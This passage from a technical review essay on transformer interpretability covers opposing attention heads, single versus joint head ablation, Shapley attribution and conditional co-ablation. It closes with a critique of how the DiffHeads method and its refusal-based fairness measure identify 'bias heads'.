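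The same two heads appear in research on what a model does when its prompt contradicts what it learned in training. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated experiments from a 2024 paper by Ortu and colleagues. Each prompt makes a false statement, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian", and then repeats the sentence without its last word. The model can copy "Indonesian" or answer "English" from memory.

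GPT-2 nearly always copies the false word, and it gave the true answer to only 412 of 10,000 prompts. Ortu and colleagues had found that heads L10H7 and L11H10 favour the true answer, and that multiplying these heads' attention to the false word raised the share of true answers to about half. They suggested that the heads do this by suppressing the copying of the false word.

Campregher and colleagues confirmed the main effect. The model gave 5,032 true answers when they multiplied the attention by 5, and 5,274 when they multiplied it by 10. The original paper had found 5 to be the best value, but the difference is small. At 100, the model broke down and gave only 70 true answers. When they strengthened random heads in the same layers by factors up to 10, the model still mostly copied the falsehood. The effect also held when they changed the wording and sentence structure.

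The heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to copy, whether it is true or false, so the reproduction did not support the idea that they select falsehoods. Campregher and colleagues replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, so that the model only had to repeat a correct statement. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference. But the share of true answers fell steadily. In GPT-2 it was below 90% when they multiplied the attention by 5 and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. In Pythia-6.9B it was also below 70% at 10, and the model's other answers were mostly words like "the" and "also".

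Much of the apparent recall in GPT-2 was also copying. In 62% of its prompts, the subject of the sentence already contained the true answer, as when a product's name includes its maker's. When the attention was multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others. Making one copied word less likely often just let the model copy another.

Campregher and colleagues also found effects that cancel within a single head. Two heads in Pythia-6.9B favoured the false answer in some categories of question and the true one in others. Their average effects on the difference between the two answers' scores were 0.00 and 0.03, so they would not stand out in an overall ranking. But one head's effect had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. A bias study could likewise miss a head that raised the score of "she" for some occupations and lowered it by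 as much for others.

### How much opposition is there in an ordinary prediction?

Opposing contributions of this size are normal. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Mark Oskin divided the predicted word's score among all the small components that contribute to it, in 18 models. The median ratio of the opposing contributions to the net score was seven, so a net score of 1 would come from some components adding 8 in total and others subtracting 7. The ratio in the invented example is five.

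The two figures are not quite comparable, because Oskin counted individual MLP neurons and single channels within attention heads. Channels in one head can cancel each other, and adding them into one total per head hides that cancellation, so the ratio for whole heads can only be the same or lower.

Oskin also looked for components that suppress a particular rival answer. He took pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions, and tested whether the model suppressed the losing word. In at least 95% of pairs, the components on balance raised the losing word, but raised the winner more. Removing eight of the components that most strongly supported the winner changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight components that opposed the loser made the loser win in only 8% to 26% of pairs, and would have helped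 any other word about as much.

So most opposition does not seem to be aimed at a specific answer. This is compatible with copy suppression, because L10H7 acts on words that have already appeared in the text, and Oskin's losing words did not have to appear there. But it is evidence against treating every negative contribution as part of a rival mechanism.

Patrawala and colleagues found that MLPs tend to oppose the output of both the attention layer and the MLP before them, while attention layers tend to reinforce each other. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) tested whether the MLPs' opposition filters out information that doesn't fit the context. The part of the opposition that depended on the previous layer's output was about equally strong whether that output fitted the context well or badly, with one partial exception among six models. An MLP can therefore oppose a bias head's output without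 responding to its social content.

Some groups of opposing heads have a recognisable function, though it may not be the obvious one. Gao and Gao (*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B twelve sentences labelled with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and had it label another sentence. They found 24 heads that lower the score of the most recent label. Ablating all 24 raised the margin of the correct label by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22.

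The heads had been correcting a bias towards recent labels, and without them the model favours whichever label came last. The average margin did not show this because the order of the examples varied, so on that evidence alone the heads seemed to hinder the model. Anyone who removes opposing heads should therefore check for other biases besides the one they are measuring. The effect was also spread across the heads, since none of the 24 changed the margin by more than 0.13 on its own.

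### When removing "bias neurons" makes the bias worse

The most direct evidence of opposing effects on social bias comes from MLP neurons. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, compared prompts that differ in one demographic word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and looked for the neurons whose activations changed most. If $\bar a^{(1)}_p$ and $\bar a^{(2)}_p$ are a neuron's average activations on the two prompts in pair $p$, its score over $|P|$ pairs is

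$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_p \left|\bar a^{(1)}_p - \bar a^{(2)}_p\right|$$

They zeroed between 1 and 40 of the top neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the right response is that one cannot tell. In the clear questions, it does. A positive score means that the model leans towards the stereotype, and a negative score means that it leans the other way. These are the scores for religion:

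| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced the bias on ambiguous questions but increased it on clear ones, and zeroing 40 increased both. In the larger model, zeroing 20 neurons nearly removed the bias on ambiguous questions and reversed it on clear ones.

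The models' text varied in the same way. Zeroing five neurons in the smaller model made its continuation of a sentence about a Black man and a police officer less violent, but introduced racial hostility into one about a Latino family. In another experiment, passengers attacked a Sikh man in the original continuation and had him removed from the flight in the altered one, so the bias changed form without disappearing. Martra and colleagues chose these examples to show the range of outcomes, which means we can't infer from them how common each outcome is.

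Martra and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the absolute value in their score. The score measures how much a neuron's activation changes with the demographic word, but not whether it rises or falls, so the selected set can contain both neurons that promote the stereotype and neurons that oppose it. They propose a signed score, but it would also have to include each neuron's effect on the answer. Suppose the activations of two neurons both rise by 0.4 when "Christian" becomes "Muslim", but one neuron's output makes the stereotyped answer more likely and the other's makes it less likely. A score based only on the signed change in activation would be the same for both.

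Martra and colleagues contrast their results with those of Voria and colleagues, who selected neurons in BERT that promoted the stereotyped answer. Zeroing those neurons consistently made the model less confident in that answer. The contrast fits the explanation, although the two studies used different models and measures.

The experiments did not include randomly chosen neurons as a control, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. Martra and colleagues point out that the overall scores for ambiguous and clear questions moved in opposite directions in six of eight experiments on the smaller model. But if the two directions were as unrelated as coin tosses, they would differ in at least six of eight experiments about 14% of the time. The reversal in the larger model is more persuasive evidence that the neurons affect the answers.

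They also conclude that the neurons regulate how the model expresses bias and do not store stereotypes. The evidence does not establish this, because a set that mixes neurons promoting bias with neurons opposing it would produce the same results, whether or not any of them regulates anything.

### Suppressing stereotypes or suppressing predictions?

The studies of bias heads also contain signs of opposition. For example, masking some heads in BERT slightly raised Yang and colleagues' bias measure. The history of L10H7 is a good reason to test first whether such heads suppress whatever the model is about to predict, rather than stereotypes in particular.

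The test is to change which answer the model favours without making that answer a stereotype. Campregher and colleagues did the equivalent when they replaced the falsehood with the fact. For a head that lowers "she" after "The nurse said that", the possible explanations predict different contributions to the margin of "she" over "he":

| Prompt | Favoured pronoun | Head opposes stereotypes | Head opposes any prediction | Head always favours "he" |
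|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | she | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| The man said that | he | Near zero | Positive | Negative |
| The nurse adjusted his tie and said that | he | Near zero or negative | Positive | Negative |

The first two prompts make a good pair in GPT-2 because the model's preferences on them are similar in size and opposite in direction. A head that opposes whichever answer the model favours should contribute similar amounts with opposite signs on the two prompts. Before using the third prompt, the researcher would have to confirm that the model favours "he". The researcher should also test many occupations and report the results for each separately, because a head's effects on different occupations can cancel out in an average.

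A second step would be to strengthen the head and see whether "he" becomes less likely after "The man said that". If it does, the head makes correct pronouns less likely as well as stereotyped ones, so strengthening it would be a poor way to make the model fairer.

A head that only suppresses copying would have little to attend to in "The nurse said that", because the prompt does not contain the word "she". To test for copy suppression, the researcher could add an earlier sentence in which "she" refers to someone else and see whether the head's effect grows. In tests like BBQ, the text names both groups before asking about them, so a copy-suppressing head could lower the score of whichever group the model was about to name, and the result would look like resistance to the stereotype.

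In Yang and colleagues' test with swapped gendered words, the heads that showed no significant difference in attention included the opposing ones. This gives some reason to doubt that the opposing heads respond to stereotypes in particular. The evidence is weak, though, because the test pooled them with heads that have no effect on bias and measured where the heads attend, not what they output.

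## What can be concluded from ablating one head, or several together?

Removing one head can lower the bias score, raise it or leave it unchanged, and it can also make the whole model worse. Each result has several possible explanations, and researchers can rule out some of them only by removing several heads together.

### Four results of removing one head

If ablating a head lowers the bias score, the head's output affected the score on those prompts, given that replacement value and with every other head intact. The head doesn't necessarily carry information about gender. Ablating a head that helps the model find the subject of the sentence would also lower the score, because the model has to find "nurse" before it can apply a stereotype about nurses. The score may also have fallen because the ablation flattened the model's predictions in general.

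The fall in the margin when a head is removed also doesn't measure that head's share of the bias. Suppose an early head collects the association with women at "nurse" and a later head moves it to "that". Removing either one takes away the whole margin, so by this measure each would account for 100% of the bias and the two together for 200%. In CLIP, the four heads' separate effects also added up to more than their joint effect, though the mismatch was less extreme.

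If the score does not change when a head is ablated, the rest of the model can produce the same score without that head. The head may be irrelevant, another head may supply the same signal, later components may have made up for the loss, or the head's effects on different occupations may have cancelled out in the average. The experiment may also be flawed. The replacement value may have left the signal nearly intact, and a measure that records only which answer scores higher will miss any change too small to reverse the order.

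Recording the margin for every prompt deals with some of these problems, and comparing the head's direct effect with its total effect can reveal compensation. Neither method will detect two early heads that pass the same information to a later one, because those heads have no direct effect and removing just one of them changes nothing.

If the score rises after a head is removed, the head was lowering it on balance, perhaps because it suppresses whatever the model is about to predict. The head may instead carry evidence about the particular person, such as "his" in "The nurse adjusted his tie", and without that evidence the model falls back on the stereotype. Later components may also overcompensate for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda found tokens that a model predicted better without a head that had been helping to predict them. If the same happened with a stereotype, removing a head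 that promotes it would make the bias worse.

How strongly a head opposes an answer also depends on which other heads are present. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, removed groups of heads from the name circuit in GPT-2 small and measured the margin between the right name and the wrong one. With mean ablation, removing the two heads that oppose the right name raised the margin by 2.27, but by only 0.44 when the name movers were already gone. Whether the margin rises or falls can even depend on the value that replaces a head's output. Removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.30 with mean ablation, but the figures for zero ablation imply that it rose by about 0.1.

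If ablating a head lowers the bias score but also worsens the model's other abilities, the lower score is weak evidence that the head contributes to the bias, because a damaged model can look unbiased. The head may still contribute, since one head can have several functions. The best check is to test the ablated model on a second task that requires most of the same abilities but not the stereotype.

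Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) ran a good check of this kind in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They gave five models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry in the picture was or what colour strawberries usually are. Then they removed the heads that seemed to help the models answer from memory. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads changed 68.4% of the answers about usual colours but only 2.4% of the answers about the picture, so the ablation hadn't simply broken the model. In a study of the nurse stereotype, the prompt "The man said that" could serve the same purpose as the question about the picture.

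### Two heads that can each produce the bias

An ablation that changes nothing is the hardest result to interpret. For example, suppose head A adds 2 to the margin in favour of the stereotype. Head B, in a later layer, also adds 2, but only if A is ablated. Nothing else contributes to the margin.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
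| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either head changes nothing, and removing both lowers the margin by 2. If $\Delta$ is the fall in the margin, the interaction between the heads is

$$I = \Delta(A, B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B) = 2 - 0 - 0 = 2$$

A positive interaction means that removing both heads lowers the margin by more than the two separate ablations would predict.

Which head is responsible depends on what one wants to know. A produces all of the bias in the intact model, so its direct effect is 2 and B's is 0. Neither head is necessary, although the model needs at least one of them. A third approach is to divide the credit between them with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of a joint project. For head $i$ among $n$ heads, it is

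$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all the sets of heads that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the margin when only the heads in $S$ are present. This amounts to adding the heads one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the margin rises when head $i$ joins. If A joins first, it raises the margin from 0 to 2, and B then adds nothing. If B joins first, it raises the margin to 2 because A is missing. Adding A then changes nothing, because B stops contributing. Each head gets 2 in one order and 0 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 1.

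The Shapley value therefore gives B half the credit for the bias, even though B adds nothing to it in the intact model. This is wrong as an explanation of why the model gave its answer, but it is useful to someone who wants to remove the bias, because they will have to deal with B as well.

Removing heads can't even establish that A is the active one. In another model, A and B might both always add 2 to the margin, while a later neuron subtracts 2 whenever both are present. The margin would again be 2 with either head or both, and 0 with neither. The interaction and the Shapley values would therefore be the same as before, but both heads would be active in the intact model. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to measure what each component contributes before removing anything.

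### Which head actually caused the answer?

In philosophers' standard example of such a case, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her. Philosophers call this preemption, and it matches the model in which B acts only if A is missing. If both stones hit at once and either would have been enough, the breaking is overdetermined, as in the model where both heads are active.

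McGrath and colleagues raised the same problem about language models, asking whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal. They suggested that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's account of actual causation might help, but did not work out how.

Under one version of Halpern's definition, roughly, an event caused an outcome if both happened and changing the event would have changed the outcome with some of the other variables held at their actual values. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts. In the invented model, if a researcher holds B at its actual value of 0 and removes A, the margin falls to 0, so A caused the bias. Removing B changes nothing, whatever the researcher holds fixed, so B did not cause it.

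This test is close to measuring a direct effect, except that Halpern's definition lets a researcher hold some of the other components fixed rather than all of them. An early head that acts only through later heads has no direct effect, but it can still count as a cause.

The verdict also depends on which components a researcher includes. In the model with the neuron, holding the neuron at −2 and removing either head brings the margin to 0, so each head counts as a cause. If the researcher leaves the neuron out, the two heads count as a cause only together. A real transformer has thousands of components that partly cancel each other, and a researcher could probably make a great many of them count as causes by choosing what to hold fixed. The definition also determines only whether a component is a cause, not how much it contributes. It is useful for explaining why B shouldn't be blamed, but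 it isn't yet a practical method for ranking heads.

### AND, OR and ADDER relations

Gong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues that describes relations between components as AND, OR and ADDER gates. A behaviour needs both components in an AND relation, while either one is enough in an OR relation. In an ADDER relation, their separate contributions add up. The table shows two heads that together produce a margin of 2.

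| Relation | Fall after removing A | Fall after removing B | Fall after removing both | Interaction | Margin with only A present | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 2 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As with noising and denoising, removing one head at a time misses the OR heads, and restoring one at a time misses the AND heads. Gong and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches to recover OR-like paths that standard methods miss.

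The Shapley value is the same in all three cases, so it does not show how the heads are related. It also takes a lot of computation, because even in GPT-2 small the heads form $2^{144}$ possible sets. Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method by Ghorbani and Zou, averages each neuron's effect over many sets of neurons. Most such sets leave out a large part of the model, so the average includes many states that never occur in normal use.

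Whether two components appear to interact can also depend on how a researcher divides up the model. Erramilli tested this with Tracr, a tool that turns small programs into working transformers. One program detects the letter A followed by the letter B. When the analysis included the program's detector as a component, adding up separate effects predicted the result perfectly. When it included only the detector's inputs (the previous letter and the current one), adding up separate effects explained only about half the variation, and a term for the two inputs together explained the rest. Both analyses covered the same AND computation, but in the first, the detector had already combined the inputs. Similarly, a single head that combines "nurse" with other evidence in the sentence would appear to act alone, even if the stereotype depends on the combination.

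### How far apart are single and joint ablations?

The clearest measurements come from the name circuit in GPT-2 small, where Gong and colleagues removed heads separately and together. With no heads removed, the margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate falls | Fall when removed together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
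| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing random sets of eleven heads did about as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The first two rows show how joint ablation can mislead. A researcher who removed only the three name movers together would find that their effects nearly add up and might conclude that no other head could take over. The interaction appears only when the set contains both the name movers and their backups. A bias study that removes its top ten heads together could therefore miss backups ranked much lower.

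Erramilli found a similar gap on one set of prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.46 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.35, but removing both lowered it by 1.87. If the right name led by 1.5 in a sentence, subtracting the two separate effects would leave it ahead by about 0.7, but with both groups removed the model would favour the wrong name by about 0.4.

A positive interaction can indicate opposition as well as backup. Across eight types of prompt, the interaction averaged 1.08 between the name movers and the backups, and 1.83 between the name movers and the two opposing heads. The opposing heads have less to suppress once the name movers are gone, but they don't replace them. To tell backup from opposition, a researcher also has to look at the direct effects in the intact model.

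Lietzow and colleagues counted the answers that changed when they removed heads one at a time and together. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when they removed all 21 heads did not change when they removed any one of those heads alone. In PaliGemma 3B, where they removed eight heads, the figure was 35.3%, and removing a single head could change 58.7% of the model's answers from memory.

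Lietzow and colleagues treat these percentages as a measure of redundancy, but simple addition could produce them too. If an answer leads by a margin of 3 and each of five heads contributes 0.8, removing any one head leaves the answer unchanged and removing all five reverses it, even though the heads' effects simply add. They report that removing single heads still lowered the margin by between 0.2 and 1.7, which is what we would expect if many small contributions were adding up. The two models clearly differ in how widely the effect is spread, but the percentages don't show whether any head compensates for another.

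The largest gap between individual and joint removal has a similar problem. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and picked out the components that had large gradients but seemed to matter little when removed. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times larger than expected from the individual results. But 3.1 is the average per component, and the joint effect should be compared with the sum. Ye counted about 3.5 such heads per model, so the sum would be about 11 points and the ratio about four.

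Ye's measure of accuracy also counts only perfectly sorted sequences. A sequence can stay correct despite several small errors and then fail when one more is added, so the measure can exaggerate an interaction. In two of the ten models, the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero, and Ye made no comparison with random sets. The experiment is still good evidence that components with small individual effects can have a large effect together. Ye concludes that the gradients overstated the importance of these components, but the single ablations could equally have understated it.

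*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used only the weights of GPT-2 small to work out which heads could pass information to each other, and divided the heads into groups. One group of 30 contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Mean-ablating the whole group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier in the text, while ablating the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the group removed a median of 1.9%, which makes the group result more convincing.

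So the other 25 heads matter too. Wang describes them as redundant because each has almost no effect alone, but 25 small effects could also add up to the missing 34 percentage points. Removing the 25 heads while keeping the five induction heads would help distinguish these explanations. If copying fell by about a third, the two groups would probably be contributing separately, but if it hardly fell, the induction heads would be able to compensate for the loss.

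### Finding backups by removing heads twice

Testing every pair of heads is slow. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and Llama 2 has 523,776. At the speed of Dasu and colleagues' measurements, testing every pair in Llama 2 one after another would take about 13 years.

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, avoids this by starting from heads that researchers already know to be important. It works as follows:

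1. Remove each other head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the whole starting set.
3. With the starting set gone, remove each other head again and measure how much further the output changes.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

If $z_0$ is the intact model's vector of logits, $z_S$ the logits without the starting set $S$, and $z_u$ the logits without head $u$, the score is

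$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change. For each prompt, it is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its original probability. A change that raises every logit equally therefore has size zero.

The invented model shows why the second round of removals is necessary. If we add a head C that never does anything, B and C both contribute 0 in the intact model, and removing either one changes nothing. A score based only on these measurements must therefore be the same for both heads. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the margin by 2, while removing C still changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove this in general with a similar construction. They also prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the starting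 set, including those that involve three or more heads. The method gives only this total, so we can't tell from it which members of the starting set a backup replaces.

This method ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time in GPT-2 small (an AUC of 0.941, where guessing would give 0.5). The best method that used only the intact model's gradients scored 0.665, but it scored 0.938 when Gong and colleagues compared its results before and after removing the name movers. Comparing the two states of the model helps more than the choice of how to measure importance.

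A high AUC doesn't guarantee a reliable shortlist. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Some of the others may be undocumented backups. The proof also covers only scores computed separately for each head. Gong and colleagues scored 0.96 without removing anything, by ranking heads by how much attention they gave to the right name. But that works only if researchers already know what a name mover attends to, and nobody has described a head that carries a stereotype as clearly.

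The advantage may also be smaller on other tasks. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues started from four induction heads and selected ten more. In every model, removing the heads their method chose did more damage than removing ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. The gradient method that used only the intact model did about as well, at 6.9 times.

### The cost of a wrong starting set

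Conditional co-ablation is fast enough to use on large models. It needs about two measurements per head, which took six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B with 48 prompts. The main difficulty is choosing the starting set. The matched wrong sets of three heads, which did about as much damage as the name movers, scored only about 0.40. Doing more damage didn't help either. Two other groups from the same circuit lowered the margin more than four times as much as the name movers did, but they scored 0.69 and 0.36.

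Adding unrelated heads to the right ones also made the results worse. The AUC was 0.92 with one unrelated head alongside the three name movers, and 0.74 with four. Leaving out some of the name movers did no harm, since one alone was enough for an AUC of 0.94. It therefore seems better to start with a few well-supported heads than with a long list that may contain mistakes.

Lists of bias heads are usually long, and researchers often compile them by removing one head at a time. In the invented model, both A and B would score zero under that procedure, so neither would enter the starting set. Measuring direct effects would find A. If both heads are early and have no direct effect, a researcher could find them by restoring each head's normal output in a run where both carry a neutral signal.

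The score also covers the model's whole output, so a head can rank high without affecting the pronoun margin. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the change in their direct contribution to the margin between the names, which raised the AUC to 0.971. But the top eight repeatedly included L10H7, which opposes the right name and is not a backup. In a bias study, it would be sensible to use both rankings and check whether each selected head opposed the stereotype in the intact model.

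### Measuring many heads at once

Researchers who have no reliable starting set can remove many different combinations of heads and work out the individual effects and interactions from the results. Erramilli calls this mechanistic tomography, after the method of reconstructing the inside of an object from measurements that each pass through many parts of it. Let $a_i$ be 1 if a researcher removes head $i$ and 0 otherwise. The change in the margin is then approximately

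$$y \approx \sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} a_i a_j \Gamma_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the effect of removing head $i$ alone and $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the extra effect of removing heads $i$ and $j$ together. Each combination gives one equation. If most of the terms are close to zero, a researcher can find the important ones with far fewer equations than unknowns.

Erramilli first tested this on an artificial system with 64 components and 2,080 possible terms, only four of which had any effect. Measuring 64 to 72 combinations was enough to find the interacting pairs and accurately predict the results of new combinations, whereas measuring every pair would have taken 2,016 tests. Methods that assumed no interactions explained less than half the variation in the results of new combinations, even with 256 measurements. More data couldn't help these methods because their equations had no interaction terms.

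These savings depend on having only a few important interactions, and a real model may have many small ones. Erramilli's experiment on GPT-2 small measured 240 combinations of heads from the three known groups in the name circuit. It tested interactions between the groups, not between individual heads. Treating the groups as independent explained 75.2% of the variation in combinations left out of the fitting. Adding the interaction between name movers and backups raised this to 77.4%, while adding the one between name movers and opposing heads raised it to 88.7%. On this task, knowing about opposition helped predict an ablation's effect much more than knowing about backup did.

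Some behaviours can be predicted without interaction terms. When Erramilli applied the method to how Qwen-2.5-7B refuses requests, separate effects explained 98.3% of the variation in new measurements, and adding pairwise terms made no detectable improvement. The only way to find out whether a behaviour needs these terms is to test the predictions on combinations not used in the fitting. This also guards against crediting the wrong head, because if the original combinations always remove two heads together, the data can't show which of them matters.

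Dasu and colleagues already collected data of this kind for social bias when they measured random sets of heads to train their prediction networks. The same measurements could show which pairs of heads interact. Llama 2 has over half a million possible pairs, so this would work only if a small fraction of them matter. The fitted effects would describe a model with many heads missing, so a researcher would have to check each of the strongest pairs by removing only those two heads from the intact model.

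## Does a head's bias score measure bias?

If the score researchers use to rank heads measures something other than bias, even a carefully designed ablation will test the wrong heads. Removing the top-ranked heads to see whether the model becomes fairer is a useful check only if the fairness measure is sound. S. M. Seefat Alam's *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* examines both the score and the fairness measure in a method called DiffHeads and finds serious problems with each.

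### How DiffHeads selects heads

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced DiffHeads in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*. They asked chat models 2,516 questions that force a choice between two groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Each question had two versions, one beginning with "Please give the answer directly without any reasoning process" and the other ending with "Let's think step by step". Across eight models, an average of 51.8% of the direct answers counted as unfair, compared with 9.4% of the step-by-step answers.

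Han and colleagues suspected that a few heads produce the unfair answers and lie dormant when the model reasons first. They looked for these heads as follows:

1. Collect answers to both versions and have another model, Qwen2.5-14B, label each answer fair or unfair.
2. Build a reference direction from the first few tokens of each answer.
3. Score every head by how strongly its output points in that direction, separately for fair and unfair answers.
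4. Select the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and set their outputs to zero.

The score of head $h$ on one answer is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[(W_h z_{r,h})\cdot \bar v\Big]_+^2$$

where $R$ is the set of token positions in the answer, $W_h z_{r,h}$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $r$, and $\bar v$ is the reference direction. The plus sign means that negative values become zero, so a head that only opposes the answer scores nothing. The formula doesn't mention social groups. Any connection with bias has to come from the comparison between fair and unfair answers.

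The table gives the share of direct answers that counted as unfair. In the two-turn version, the question was split across two messages.

| Model and dialogue | Original | Random heads removed | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.9% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.7% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.1% | 85.3% | 53.6% |

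By these figures, DiffHeads removed between a third and two thirds of the unfairness, while removing random heads often made it worse. Han and colleagues describe the damage to the models' other abilities as minimal, but Llama lost four percentage points on tests of mathematics and almost seven on tests of general knowledge. Qwen lost about two on each.

One experiment by Han and colleagues doesn't fit the idea of dormant heads well. They removed suspected bias heads from Qwen's last layer and measured the absolute change in unfairness. The change reached 18 points for direct answers but 60 for step-by-step answers, where the heads are supposed to do very little. An absolute change also doesn't show whether the answers became more or less fair, though Han and colleagues write that unfairness rose.

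### A refusal counts as fair

The judge model was instructed to call an answer fair if the model being tested refused to choose or gave a fair explanation, and unfair if it clearly chose one group or the answer contained other unfair content. In one example, a model answered that research consistently shows women are more likely to take on caregiving roles. The judge called this unfair, mainly because the model had not refused to choose.

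This makes the measure close to a refusal rate. Refusing is a sensible response to a question about whether men or women are more trustworthy, but a model can refuse more often without becoming more even-handed. Suppose a model is asked 100 such questions, and it chooses men 30 times, chooses women 30 times and refuses 40 times. After an edit, it chooses men 20 times, never chooses women and refuses 80 times. Its unfairness score falls from 60% to 20%, although it now chooses men whenever it answers.

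The same label is also used to select the heads and to test the result. Alam points out that using different questions for the two steps does not solve this problem. If the label mostly records refusals, selection will favour heads connected with refusing, and the test will count changes in refusing as changes in bias. A second measure of bias, like the one Yang and colleagues used for BERT, would help.

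### The correlation with length

Alam rebuilt DiffHeads from its published description and ran it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Alam used 60 questions to select heads and 80 others for testing. The prompts asked the models to play a persona, which made them much more likely to choose a group. A rule-based program labelled each answer from its first 250 characters. The label was "unfair" if the model chose a group, "fair" if it declined or hedged, and "unclassifiable" otherwise. The program's labels matched a human annotator's on 86.7% of 120 answers.

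The difference between the two kinds of prompt did replicate. Among the answers the program could classify, Qwen chose a group in 80.0% of direct answers and 22.5% of step-by-step ones. The figures for Llama were 77.8% and 16.7%. But the program could not classify a third or more of the step-by-step answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Qwen's unfair answers averaged 35 tokens and its fair ones 105, because choosing a group takes fewer words than explaining a refusal to choose. The selected heads might therefore have been more active in unfair answers only because those answers were short. Alam checked this by splitting the same answers at the median length, ignoring the fairness labels, and comparing each head's scores on long and short answers.

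Across Qwen's 784 heads, the difference between long and short answers correlated at −0.950 with the difference between unfair and fair answers. In Llama, the correlation was −0.768. In Qwen, nine of the ten heads with the highest bias scores were also among the ten most strongly associated with short answers.

The correlation also remained strong when Alam scored only the first 12 tokens of every answer, and when the analysis covered only direct answers. It reached −0.970 with a milder persona and only direct answers. These results seemed to show that the supposed bias heads were responding to length.

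But length and fairness were so closely linked in these answers that a head responding to either would correlate with both. Alam therefore varied length by instructing Qwen to answer the same 60 questions in four ways: directly, step by step, by stating a choice and explaining it in detail, and in one short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data mostly lacked. The ten selected heads stayed the same throughout.

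When Alam pooled all the answers, the correlation between head score and length was −0.758, which again seemed to confirm the explanation. The results for each instruction were very different:

| Instruction | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with the unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.68 | +0.78 |
| Think step by step | +0.22 | +0.62 |
| Choose and explain in detail | −0.28 | +0.39 |
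| Answer in one short sentence | −0.03 | +0.73 |

Unfair answers scored higher than fair ones under every instruction, but the relation between score and length changed direction from one instruction to another. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in scores. That is weak evidence by itself, because these answers were all about ten tokens long. It is stronger evidence that fair and unfair answers still had clearly different scores at such similar lengths, so length can't be the whole explanation, though it may still play a smaller part.

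Alam predicted before the experiment that the heads would follow length, but reports that the prediction was wrong. The earlier checks were all consistent with this prediction because they used data in which length and fairness were correlated.

### Wording and group names

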